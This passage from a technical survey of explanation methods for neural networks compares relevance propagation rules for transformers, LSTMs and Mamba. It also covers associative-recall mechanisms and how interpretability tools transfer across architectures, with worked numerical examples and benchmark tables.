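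But implementation invariance does not determine which scores are right, so the user still has to choose a method and a baseline. For the product of three numbers at (2, 3, 4), leave-one-out gives each number a score of 24, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero give each a score of 8, even though all three methods depend only on the function.

The best counterargument is that people also use explanations to find and repair faults. If two equivalent networks store the fact that polar bears live in the Arctic in different neurons, switching off one neuron may change the first network's behavior but not the second's. An engineer repairing one of them therefore needs to look inside it as well as query it.

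This is a convincing case for letting the scores of *internal* units depend on the computation, but a much weaker one for letting the scores of inputs depend on it. In the first grouping, the network computes an intermediate product of 6, and it is reasonable to give that product its own score, but it doesn't follow that $x_3$ contributed twice as much as $x_1$.

An ordinary transformer has a softmax between its two multiplications, so nobody can regroup them, and You and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a direct test. The grouping still affects how relevance is divided. Values get half, as $x_3$ did, while queries and keys share whatever the softmax passes on from the other half.

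You et al. suggest treating a whole attention block as one operation but leave the details to future work. For the simple product, *AttnLRP* already includes a rule that gives each of $N$ factors $1/N$ of the relevance, and it proves that these shares are the Shapley values for a baseline of zero. Applied to all three factors in one step, the rule gives each a score of 8. The problem arises when the rule is applied twice, because Shapley values computed one step at a time need not equal the Shapley values of the whole function.

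Switching to CP-LRP would not restore invariance. Its rule holds the attention matrix constant, and a program that computes $Q(K^{T}V)$ never forms an attention matrix. Someone would have to choose which factor to hold constant instead, and the scores would depend on that choice.

### Relevance for positions

The methods described so far give position codes no score. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that this loses part of the explanation. In many older transformers, the first layer receives the sum of a token vector and a position code. If one entry of the token vector is 3, the matching entry of the position code is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 8, the epsilon rule assigns 6 to the token and 2 to its position. An explainer that reports only the token's share drops the 2, which breaks conservation.

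Llama and most other recent language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. This happens in every layer, so Bakish and colleagues calculate a separate position score for each one. Each score is half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. A token's final score is the sum of the positive parts of its own relevance and of its position scores in all layers.

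For a Llama 2 model that classifies film reviews, this raised the main score on an insertion-style test from AttnLRP's 0.779 to 0.796. For Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.377. The largest improvement that Bakish and colleagues report, a 51% reduction in error for a small Llama model, came from a variant that uses only the position scores. The full method reduced that error by 39%. On vision transformers, the new method did better by an average of 4 points when the least relevant parts were removed first, but AttnLRP did better in half of the comparisons when the most relevant parts were removed first.

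Position scores alone did almost as well as AttnLRP on Llama 2 (0.771) and slightly better on Llama 3 (0.374). Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign of how much position matters. But a rotated query or key contains the word's meaning as well as its position, so its relevance may mostly reflect which words attract attention. A film review with its sentences shuffled usually keeps its sentiment, so it would be surprising if position alone explained the classification so well.

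The result also depends on how the scores are combined. When Bakish and colleagues removed the step that collects positive scores separately in each layer, the result on Llama 2 fell to 0.759, below that of plain AttnLRP. The black-box methods of Lu and Datta and of Hill and colleagues measure the effect of word order more directly, by moving words, but they need many queries, while these position scores take about one backward pass.

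### Rules for elementary operations

DynamicLRP, the version of LRP that Lee and Millan Arias built from rules for elementary operations, needs some numbers that the software used to train networks does not store. The software records every operation but keeps only the numbers it needs for gradients. For an addition $c = a + b$, both gradients are 1 whatever the inputs are, so the software does not keep $a$ and $b$, which LRP needs to divide the relevance of $c$ between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division, follows the record further back until it finds stored numbers from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$, and then carries out the postponed steps. Lee and Millan Arias call such a postponed step a promise.

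DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on a removal test with a vision transformer. DynamicLRP was faster, processing 9.7 images per second compared with AttnLRP's 6.0, but it used more memory. In question answering, DynamicLRP's top-scoring token was within the correct answer 94% of the time for RoBERTa and 95% for Flan-T5.

Even if the software covers every operation, someone still has to choose which rule to use for each. For the vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias set the software to skip the softmax, much as CP-LRP does, and adjusted the rule that reduces noise. A new architecture may need no new code but still require someone to make and test such choices.

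Working at the level of single operations can also make the scores depend more on how the program is written. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the relevance of a sum in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Suppose the sum is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 and its relevance is 2. If the program starts by adding the first two numbers, the three numbers get scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 1. If it starts with the last two, they get 1.5, 0.33 and 0.17, so the rule violates implementation invariance even for addition. The epsilon rule gives 3, −2 and 1 in both cases, and the negative score shows that the second number lowered the result.

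For Mamba, Lee and Millan Arias confirmed that DynamicLRP has rules for 3,397 of the 3,421 operations in the computation graph, but they did not test whether the resulting scores are faithful.

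## Relevance propagation through gates and memory: LSTMs and Mamba

An LSTM multiplies signals by gates at every step, so LRP had to deal with products in recurrent networks before it reached transformers. An LSTM's memory cell updates its contents by

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, z_t$$

where $z_t$ is a signal computed from the current input, $f_t$ is the forget gate and $i_t$ is the input gate. A further gate controls how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed a simple rule for such products: the signal gets all the relevance and the gate gets none.

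The gate still affects how relevance is split. Suppose the old memory is 2 with a forget gate of 0.8, and the new signal is 0.8 with an input gate of 0.5. The new memory is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2. If its relevance is 10, the old memory gets 8 and the signal gets 2. With a forget gate of 0.3, the new memory would be 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the old memory would get 6 and the signal 4. Arras and colleagues reason that the gate has already controlled how much of the signal gets through, so it needs no relevance score of its own.

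*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) adds a mathematical argument for crediting the signal rather than the gate. The method is to find the nearest point where the product of the two is zero and credit whatever has to change to reach it. A sigmoid gate can approach zero but never reach it, so only the signal can make the product zero. The argument is exact if the signal is linear and approximate for standard LSTMs, which apply a tanh function to the signal.

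The rule also makes relevance fade with distance, because each step back multiplies an old event's share by another forget gate. If every forget gate is 0.9, an event 20 steps back keeps 12% of its share. The event's trace in the memory has faded by the same factor, so the low score is accurate for this path.

### Sums and differences

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested the rule on networks for which they knew the correct explanation. They trained LSTMs with a single memory cell to read a sequence of numbers and add, or subtract, the two that were marked. In a correct explanation, the score of each marked number should follow its value, with the sign reversed if the network subtracts it, and the unmarked numbers should score zero.

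On the addition task, scores from the signal rule, Gradient×Input and leave-one-out all correlated above 0.999 with the marked numbers. Splitting relevance equally between gate and signal gave correlations of only 0.29 and 0.51. Subtraction is harder because the network has to remember which number came first. The table shows averages over 50 networks.

| Explainer | Correlation with first number (ideal: 1) | Correlation with second number (ideal: −1) | Share of scores on the two numbers |
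|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient×Input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional split | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |

The failure of leave-one-out scores, which need only queries, may be due to how the explainer removed numbers rather than to a general limit of black-box explainers. It set the whole input at a step to zero, and no training sequence contained an empty step. Arras and colleagues suspect that the networks reacted to the unfamiliar input. An explainer that replaced a marked number with another marked number should do much better. The networks' mean squared error on new sequences was below 0.0001, so the output would change by almost exactly the difference between the two numbers.

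The signal rule's scores got worse when the LSTMs had more than one memory cell, perhaps because those networks also stored the numbers' values in their gates.

On real text, the signal rule did about as well as leave-one-out queries when the network's classification was correct. The researchers used an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five levels of sentiment and removed up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, starting with the highest-scoring word. They scaled the loss of accuracy so that random removal counts as 0 and leave-one-out scores based on probabilities count as 100. The signal rule reached 97, Gradient×Input 66 and the equal split −3. The test favours leave-one-out, which also scores words by removing them. When the task was to find the words that caused a misclassification, the signal rule reached only 49.

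In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) also assigned no relevance to the gates. They tested whether explainers find the subject that a verb agrees with, and LRP was one of the two best methods.

### An event that works through a gate

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues devised a small game in which an agent moves along a line and collects coins, which count only if it has already picked up a moneybag. They trained an LSTM to predict the final reward. The network stored the moneybag in its memory and used it to open the input gate of a cell that counts coins. Because the moneybag affected the prediction through a gate, the signal rule gave it no relevance.

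The equal and proportional splits, which had failed at arithmetic, both detected the moneybag. A leave-one-out score would probably detect it too, since the coins are worth nothing without it. The team had simplified this LSTM to make relevance easier to trace, removing the forget and output gates and letting the input enter the memory only as a signal, but the moneybag still reached the coin counter's gate through another cell. In transformers, CP-LRP also misses words that only direct attention.

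### Where Mamba breaks conservation

A Mamba block sends its input down two paths. One applies a short convolution, the SiLU activation function and the state update, and the other computes a gate. The block then multiplies the two results. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues started from Gradient×Input and found three steps at which the total relevance changes. Their method, MambaLRP, fixes all three by treating chosen terms as constants during the backward pass.

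SiLU computes $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. For $x = 2$ the output is 1.76, but Gradient×Input returns 2.18, because it also credits $x$ for its effect on the sigmoid. Holding $\sigma(x)$ constant when computing the gradient gives 1.76.

The gate causes a larger error because both of its factors depend on the same input. In the simplest case, $y = x \cdot x$, an input of $x = 3$ gives an output of 9. The gradient is 6, so Gradient×Input returns 18. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, as the short version of AttnLRP does. The output is still 9, but the gradient is now 3, so the score is also 9.

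The remaining step is the state update. Mamba computes the multipliers in this update from the input, a mechanism known as selection. MambaLRP holds the multipliers constant:

$$h_t = [\bar{A}_t]_{\text{const}}\, h_{t-1} + [\bar{B}_t]_{\text{const}}\, x_t, \qquad y_t = [C_t]_{\text{const}}\, h_t$$

If the multipliers are fixed, the recurrence is linear and relevance passes through it without loss. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares explanations with human gaze, also notes this.

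This repair discards the token's effect on the decay factor, as an invented example shows. The old memory is 4, and a new token has the value 0.5. The decay factor is 1 minus the token's value, or 0.5, so the new memory is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 = 2.5$. Gradient×Input gives the old memory 2 and the token −1.5, which add up to only 0.5. The token's score combines +0.5 for what it adds and −2 for what it erases. With the decay factor held constant, the scores are 2 and 0.5, which add up to 2.5 as they should, but the token's score no longer includes the −2.

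But the token's score has changed sign. Without the token, the memory would have stayed at 4, so the token lowered it by 1.5. MambaLRP's score is positive because it includes only what the token wrote into the memory.

### How MambaLRP scored

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested language models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on four tasks: predicting the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), the medical occupation described in a short biography, whether one sentence implies another (SNLI), and the emotion in a tweet. For ImageNet photographs they used Vim-S, a vision version of Mamba. The faithfulness score is again the area between the two removal curves, and higher is better. The text columns show results for the largest model.

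| Explainer | Film reviews | Biographies | SNLI | Emotion | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 | 4.715 |
| Basic LRP | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 | 2.548 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 | 2.676 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 0.530 | 2.427 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 | 1.217 |
| Gradient×Input | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −1.533 | −0.018 |

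MambaLRP led in every column, and it took about as long as Gradient×Input (0.03 seconds per biography on the smallest model, compared with 0.97 for Integrated Gradients). Every rival used gradients, relevance rules or a form of attention, all of which require access to the network. The comparison did not include LIME, SHAP or any other black-box explainer, which works from queries alone, so the results do not show whether MambaLRP outperforms those methods.

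The team also switched off one repair at a time.

| Version | Film reviews, smallest model | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate repair | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the state-update repair | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The state-update repair matters most by far, which is surprising because holding the decay factor constant hid a real effect in the invented example. A likely reason is that gradients through the selection mechanism become very noisy over a long sequence, so an explanation that ignores selection can still rank the inputs better than one that includes it badly. The 0.144 is hard to reconcile with the 2.548 for basic LRP, which apparently also has no special rule for the state update.

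Another comparison applied the old LSTM rule, which gives the gate no relevance, to Mamba. The rule lowered the score from 1.978 to 1.577 on film reviews and from 4.715 to 3.592 on ImageNet. This may be because the nearest-zero argument for the rule relies on a gate that can never be zero. Mamba computes its gate with SiLU, which is zero when its input is zero and has no upper limit, so the argument no longer gives a reason to favour the signal over the gate.

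### Mamba as hidden attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, took a different approach a few months earlier. They expanded the state update over all the steps:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t \Bigl(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} \bar{A}_k\Bigr) \bar{B}_j$$

The number $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the output at step $t$, so the weights form a matrix like a transformer's attention matrix. If every $\bar{B}$ and $C$ is 1 and the decay factors at steps 2 and 3 are 0.5 and 0.1, the weights of the three tokens in the third output are 0.05, 0.1 and 1. Without a softmax, the weights need not sum to 1 and can be negative.

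Researchers can therefore apply tools made for transformers to Mamba. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf adapted attention rollout and built Mamba-Attribution, which combines the hidden weights with gradients to explain a particular class. A small vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, each with its own matrix, while a transformer of similar size has three attention heads. Both methods average over the channels, so weights of opposite sign can cancel out.

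"The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models" compares Mamba-Attribution's maps with those of a vision transformer by removing pixels and measuring average accuracy. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, accuracy was 16.6% for Mamba-Attribution and 15.4% for the transformer's version (lower is better). When the least relevant were removed first, it was 39.6% for Mamba-Attribution and 48.1% for the transformer's version (higher is better). The paper cautions against reading this as a ranking of the two architectures, because Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower its accuracy in both tests.

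Hidden attention and MambaLRP both treat the result of selection as fixed, so neither assigns relevance to a token for changing the decay. With the multipliers held constant, MambaLRP divides the relevance of $y_t$ among the tokens in proportion to $\alpha_{t,j}\,x_j$. Unlike hidden attention, it multiplies by the token's value, keeps the signs and follows the relevance through the rest of the block. These differences probably account for much of its lead over Mamba-Attribution, 4.715 to 2.676 on ImageNet.

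Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, closed part of this gap by including the short convolution, activations, normalisation and gate in the hidden matrix. Their formulation also covers Griffin and RWKV, two other gated architectures with a linear recurrence, and they report that the fuller matrices improve existing attribution methods. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also expect their rules to work for other models with multiplicative gates. Since LRP works one layer at a time, a hybrid network could in principle use AttnLRP's rules for its attention layers and MambaLRP's for its state space layers.

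### Giving selection its share

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), the newest of these methods, also assigns credit to selection. It explains the difference between the output for an image and the output for a reference, by default several images of random noise. The paper applies it to VMamba, a vision model that reads an image's patches in four orders. When two factors in a product both differ from their reference values, MambaLIFT divides their joint effect equally between them.

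In the invented memory example with a reference of zero, the old memory alone would contribute 4 and the token alone 0.5. Together they produce 2.5, which is 2 less than the sum of their separate contributions. Their joint effect is therefore −2, and each receives half of that effect.

| Explainer | Old memory | New token | Total (memory is 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
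| MambaLRP | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| MambaLIFT | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

MambaLIFT conserves relevance and shows that the token lowered the memory. Its scores for this step are the Shapley values, though Kakati and Puhan point out that its scores for a whole network are not Shapley values. In the smaller VMamba model, selection had negative relevance in nine of 14 blocks.

Crediting selection improved the test scores only slightly. On 1,000 new images with removed pixels set to the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 on the smaller model and 3.81 on the larger one, compared with 3.88 and 3.72 for MambaLRP. When the removed pixels were blurred instead, the two methods scored about the same. On the smaller model, MambaLIFT took 3.2 seconds per image, even with its four references processed together, while MambaLRP took 0.06.

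A noise-reducing rule for convolutions, unrelated to selection, made a bigger difference. Both methods can apply this rule, which is similar to the one that helped CP-LRP on images. On the images used for tuning, it raised MambaLRP's score from 1.89 to 3.85 and MambaLIFT's from 2.79 to 4.10. Much of the apparent advantage of an architecture-specific explainer may therefore come from how it treats the ordinary layers.

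Kakati and Puhan also raise doubts about conservation, the principle behind MambaLRP. MambaLRP conserves relevance only approximately on VMamba, where its scores typically missed the output by 31% for the smaller model and 19% for the larger. Biases and similar constants absorb relevance, and VMamba has more of them than Vim-S. MambaLIFT avoids this because constants cancel when it subtracts the reference output. But many different explanations can conserve relevance exactly. When Kakati and Puhan carried relevance back through the memory using only the reference's decay factors, the total was still exact, but the new pixel ranking had a correlation of only 0.54 with the original. Changing the reference from the average colour to black reduced the correlation to 0.11. Conservation also held when they deliberately introduced an error into the derivative of SiLU.

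The most serious problem was that a mechanism's relevance did not reliably predict how the output would change when that mechanism alone was reset to its reference value. The correlation between the two was 0.29 for the content entering the memory, −0.09 for selection and −0.11 for the memory carried between steps. MambaLIFT attributed 30% of the output difference to memory, yet the output went up when the network was prevented from carrying anything specific to the image from one step to the next. An engineer who used these shares to decide which part of the network to change could easily choose the wrong one.

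### Recent tokens, distant tokens and a passkey

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used MambaLRP to examine how far back in a text Mamba language models use information from. They gave the smallest model 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, had it generate the first ten tokens of a summary, and identified the ten most relevant input tokens for each generated token. Most were among the last few input tokens, but some were spread throughout the text. When the model gave 1972 as the year of an album's release, MambaLRP highlighted dates from much earlier passages.

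Llama 3, explained with the older attention rules, also favoured recent tokens but made more use of tokens at middle distances. Llama 2 spread its relevance more evenly, but past its training length of 4,096 tokens it produced nonsense, and the tokens with high relevance were mostly line breaks and the start marker. High relevance on distant tokens is evidently not a sign that a model uses the text well. The models also differed greatly in size, with 8 billion parameters in Llama 3 and 130 million in Mamba. No experiment removed the distant tokens to check that the outputs depended on them.

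Pitorro and Treviso (2025) reached a less favourable view of Mamba's memory in *LaTIM*, which breaks the model's computation down into contributions between pairs of tokens. Mamba has trouble recalling facts from long texts, and they suggest this may be because its focus on the relevant tokens is sparse and decays with distance.

The passkey test, often called a needle-in-a-haystack test, checks such recall directly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a number in up to 2,048 tokens of repeated filler sentences and asked a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters to return it. They also checked whether the hidden number was among the two most relevant tokens, allowing two because the top score usually went to the token just before the answer. In most cases, the model answered correctly and the number was among those two tokens.

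One text whose passkey was 6300 also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". The model gave the right answer, but the relevance fell on the room number. An accuracy score would have missed this mistake, and so would a black-box explainer that deleted only one of the numbers, because the other copy would remain. Someone who suspected the mistake could test for it, needing only another query, by changing the room number to 6400. If the answer changed to 6400 too, that would confirm what the relevance scores suggested.

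## Associative recall: the same answers by different internal routes

*Associative recall* is a passkey test reduced to a few symbols. A network reads a list of pairs followed by one more symbol, such as "A 4, B 7, C 2, B", and has to answer 7. The letters in the pairs are keys, the numbers are their values, and the final letter is the query. The pairings are random for each sequence, so the network has to read them from the input.

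A network can do this in at least two ways. In *induction*, the usual account of how transformers solve the task, the first layer copies information about B to the position of the 7. The second layer then matches the query to that information and copies the 7. In *direct retrieval*, a single layer copies the answer to the position of the query. Both methods produce the answer 7, so the output alone doesn't show which one the network used.

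### Locating the link between key and value

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small two-layer networks of seven designs on sequences of 32 pairs, with a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. To find where each network linked a key to its value, they used interchange interventions, which overwrite an activation inside the network with one from a different input:

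1. Run the network on the original sequence and save its activations.
2. Change the key, for example to "A 4, D 7, C 2, B". The network can no longer find the answer, and its probability for 7 collapses.
3. Run the changed sequence again, but restore the original activation at one position, just before the second layer.
4. Check whether the probability of 7 recovers.

If the probability of the correct answer recovers at the value's position, the first layer had stored the key there, which is induction. Recovery at the query's position means the first layer had already retrieved the answer, and recovery at the key's position means the second layer retrieves it. The table shows the average probability for the widest networks.

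| Architecture | Original | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

Based and DeltaNet use linear attention, which drops the softmax so the network can use a fixed-size memory. Based adds short convolutions, and Hyena relies on long ones. The remaining designs, H3 and BaseConv, stayed below 10%.

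If Mamba retrieves the answer in one layer, it should not need a second. One-layer Mamba networks got 96% of the answers right, compared with 91% for the two-layer version, while one-layer transformers failed to learn the task.

The contrast became less sharp when Arora and colleagues examined Mamba's layers. Mamba's short convolution mixes each token with the three before it. Networks with no convolution, or with one that covered only the current token, did not learn the task. In nine of the ten Mamba networks with more than negligible accuracy, the first layer's convolution carried information about the key to the next key. In the example, information about B ends up at C, together with the 7. The paper therefore concludes that Mamba also performs induction, but within one layer and with a different component. Whether the two architectures use the same mechanism depends on how detailed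 the description is.

The architecture does not determine the internal route either. In a second task, a grammar generates the sequences, and a key can be several symbols away from its value. Mamba learned this task even without its short convolution, and without it Mamba used two-layer induction, as the transformer does.

### Identical scores for different routes

Suppose that a transformer and a Mamba network both answer every recall sequence correctly. This is plausible. The transformers in the experiment got all their test sequences right, and *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer Mamba can achieve perfect recall if its memory is large enough, though the size the proof requires is impractical.

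An explainer that blanks out symbols would create inputs for which the task defines no right answer, so the explainer here makes only changes that produce another valid sequence. It can swap the keys A and B, replace the 7 with a 9, or replace the query B with C. The output is 1 if the network answers 7, and 0 otherwise.

| Changes | Input | Answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A 4, B 7, C 2, B | 7 | 1 |
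| keys | B 4, A 7, C 2, B | 4 | 0 |
| value | A 4, B 9, C 2, B | 9 | 0 |
| query | A 4, B 7, C 2, C | 2 | 0 |
| keys and value | B 4, A 9, C 2, B | 4 | 0 |
| keys and query | B 4, A 7, C 2, C | 2 | 0 |
| value and query | A 4, B 9, C 2, C | 2 | 0 |
| all | B 4, A 9, C 2, C | 2 | 0 |

Any single change takes the output from 1 to 0, so the value, the query and the order of the keys each have a leave-one-out score of 1. To compute the Shapley values, the explainer starts from the last row and undoes the changes one at a time. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when the explainer undoes the last remaining change. Each change comes last in a third of the possible orderings, so each Shapley value is 1/3.

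Both networks give the same eight answers, so they get the same scores. This is an example of implementation invariance. Neither another formula nor more queries would distinguish the networks, as long as the queries are valid recall sequences.

The two networks might well respond differently to blanks or deletions and so get different scores. That difference would show how each network handles a malformed sequence, but it would not by itself show which one uses two-layer induction.

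### Longer inputs and different prompts

Real networks fail in different ways depending on the route they use. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while any model with a fixed-size memory fails once the string is too long for that memory to hold.

Koren and colleagues worked out how this happens in Mamba. The convolution lines up each key with its value, and the memory adds up compressed products of all the pairs, much like a hash table. Multiplying the memory by the query makes the matching value stand out, but every other pair adds some noise. For a simplified one-layer Mamba and a single query, the probability of a correct answer is approximately

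$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $N$ is the state size, $D$ the width of the network, $N_f$ the number of pairs, $V$ the vocabulary size and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With $N = 16$, $D = 64$ and $V = 1{,}024$, the formula gives 97% for 16 pairs but only 44% for 64. An attribution for a correct answer at 16 pairs would give no warning of this. The full Mamba followed the same curve once the researchers had adjusted a constant, and the accuracy of pretrained Mamba-2 models also fell as the number of facts grew.

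But someone who knows only the architecture can easily misjudge why a model recalls poorly. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained a single DeltaNet layer directly on recall, with the same memory size as one layer of their language models. It retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of about 16,000 tokens. Their language models recalled far less than this result suggests they could, apparently because ordinary text gives them little practice. Only 1.7% of its tokens completed a rare word pair that had already appeared in the context. Repeating sentences and giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant context, in only the last fifth of training, closed the gap with an ordinarily trained transformer on long-distance recall, but made general language modelling slightly worse.

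The wording of the prompt also affects how much models appear to differ in recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto edited documents so that they contained a different answer to a trivia question, then checked whether the models gave the new answer. With the original question, a transformer did so 16.4% of the time and a fixed-memory model, Kimi Delta Attention, 14.4%. When the prompt instead supplied the four words that came just before the answer in the document, the figures were 73.8% and 60.3%, so the gap between the models grew from 2 to 13.5 percentage points.

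### What queries can settle

A defender of black-box explainers can cite this last result as support, since it came from prompts and answers alone. If two mechanisms lead to different outputs, some query will show the difference. For instance, adding more pairs would expose Mamba's limited memory without anyone inspecting the network's internals. If the outputs never differ, a bank customer who wants to know why the bank blocked a payment has no reason to care which layer retrieved the information.

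This reply seems right for the customer. For people who have to anticipate failures, it is less comforting, because the existence of a revealing query doesn't mean that anyone will try it. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, and a hypothesis about the mechanism is often what suggests a good test. Knowing that Mamba's convolution reaches back only three tokens, a tester might insert filler between a key and its value. (A transformer trained only on neighbouring pairs might fail this test too, so the result would need careful reading.)

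*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that a model's internals help predict its behaviour. In predicting whether a language model would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input, features with a causal role in the model's behaviour did better than features chosen without regard to causation. That comparison does not show how well carefully designed queries would have done.

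Knowing the mechanism also doesn't always tell you which network will generalise. Arora and colleagues held back a fifth of the query and answer combinations in their grammar task from training. The widest transformer scored 96% on familiar combinations and 68% on new ones. Mamba's accuracy also dropped. Across the architectures, induction generalised no better than direct retrieval.

The reply is weakest when somebody wants to change the network. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied a Mamba model with 370 million parameters on short texts about three friends. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give away a necklace, and the model has to name the recipient, Lucas. Much of the computation happens in layer 39 of 48, where the convolution moves each name's information one token forward. Editing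 the activation at that next token, by subtracting the average for one name and adding the average for another, changed the model's answer as intended more than 95% of the time. An attribution would have identified the names that matter, but not which layer to edit or that the information sits one token later.

Knowing where retrieval happens also helps designers of hybrid networks, which combine attention with state space or other recurrent layers. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in three such models, and retrieval fell to 0%. Keeping 15% of the attention heads left it nearly perfect. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid made from a Llama model by keeping the 20 attention heads most important for retrieval and replacing the other 492 with state space heads. In this hybrid,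 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with only 5 of the 492 state space heads.

### Taking tools from transformers to Mamba

An early test of whether tools for studying internals survive a change of architecture was encouraging. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three transformer tools to Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design:

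- Steering adds a vector to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. Both models barely responded for some behaviours.
- The tuned lens translates the activations of middle layers into predictions of the next word. As in transformers, these predictions got better with depth.
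- Probes are simple classifiers trained on activations. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and checked whether a probe could still recover the right answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, a standard probe scored 0.76 for Mamba and 0.69 for the transformer.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced how a model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball". This came closer to finding circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a task, than the work of Paulo and colleagues, who did not test tools for finding them. Sharma and colleagues replaced Jordan with Pelé, restored single activations from the original run and recorded when "basketball" came back. In Mamba, as in transformers, restoring activations in the early and middle layers at the last token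 of the person's name had a strong effect. A small change to one weight matrix could also replace a fact in either architecture.

In a transformer, researchers can cut the connection between two particular tokens by blocking the attention between them. This is difficult in Mamba because its convolution and the nonlinear step after it mix the tokens, so Sharma and colleagues could only block a token's influence on all later tokens at once.

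The models also seem to represent similar concepts. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features, to match each feature of the transformer Pythia with its closest counterpart in Mamba. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starts, so changing the architecture made little more difference than retraining the same model. They also found an induction circuit in Mamba that resembles the transformer's, except that Mamba often writes a token's information into its memory one position late. This delay fits the shift found in the name task and in the small recall networks.

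More recent results are mixed. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) found no systematic divergence between the features of small Mamba and Pythia models. But *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba and transformer circuits had similar activations (0.78) and much less similar functions (0.23), so features that respond to the same words may still function differently.

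### Shared mechanisms and multiple circuits

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) disputes that transformers and state space models retrieve information differently. When large pretrained models of both types answered multiple-choice questions, their heads played the same two roles. A "gather" head condenses each answer option into its last token, and an "aggregate" head combines these summaries to pick a letter. In a pruned version of Llama 3.1, disabling a single head of either kind reduced accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the level of random guessing. State space models used more heads for this, with blurrier attention patterns.

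Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's shallow networks and artificial tasks. That is probably part of the reason, but the two sets of findings are also more similar than they seem. Induction roughly means collecting information at one position and fetching it later, and the convolution experiments showed that Mamba does this too. The remaining difference is which component collects the information and how precisely. These details matter much more to an engineer who wants to edit or improve the model than to someone who wants a general account of how it finds an answer.

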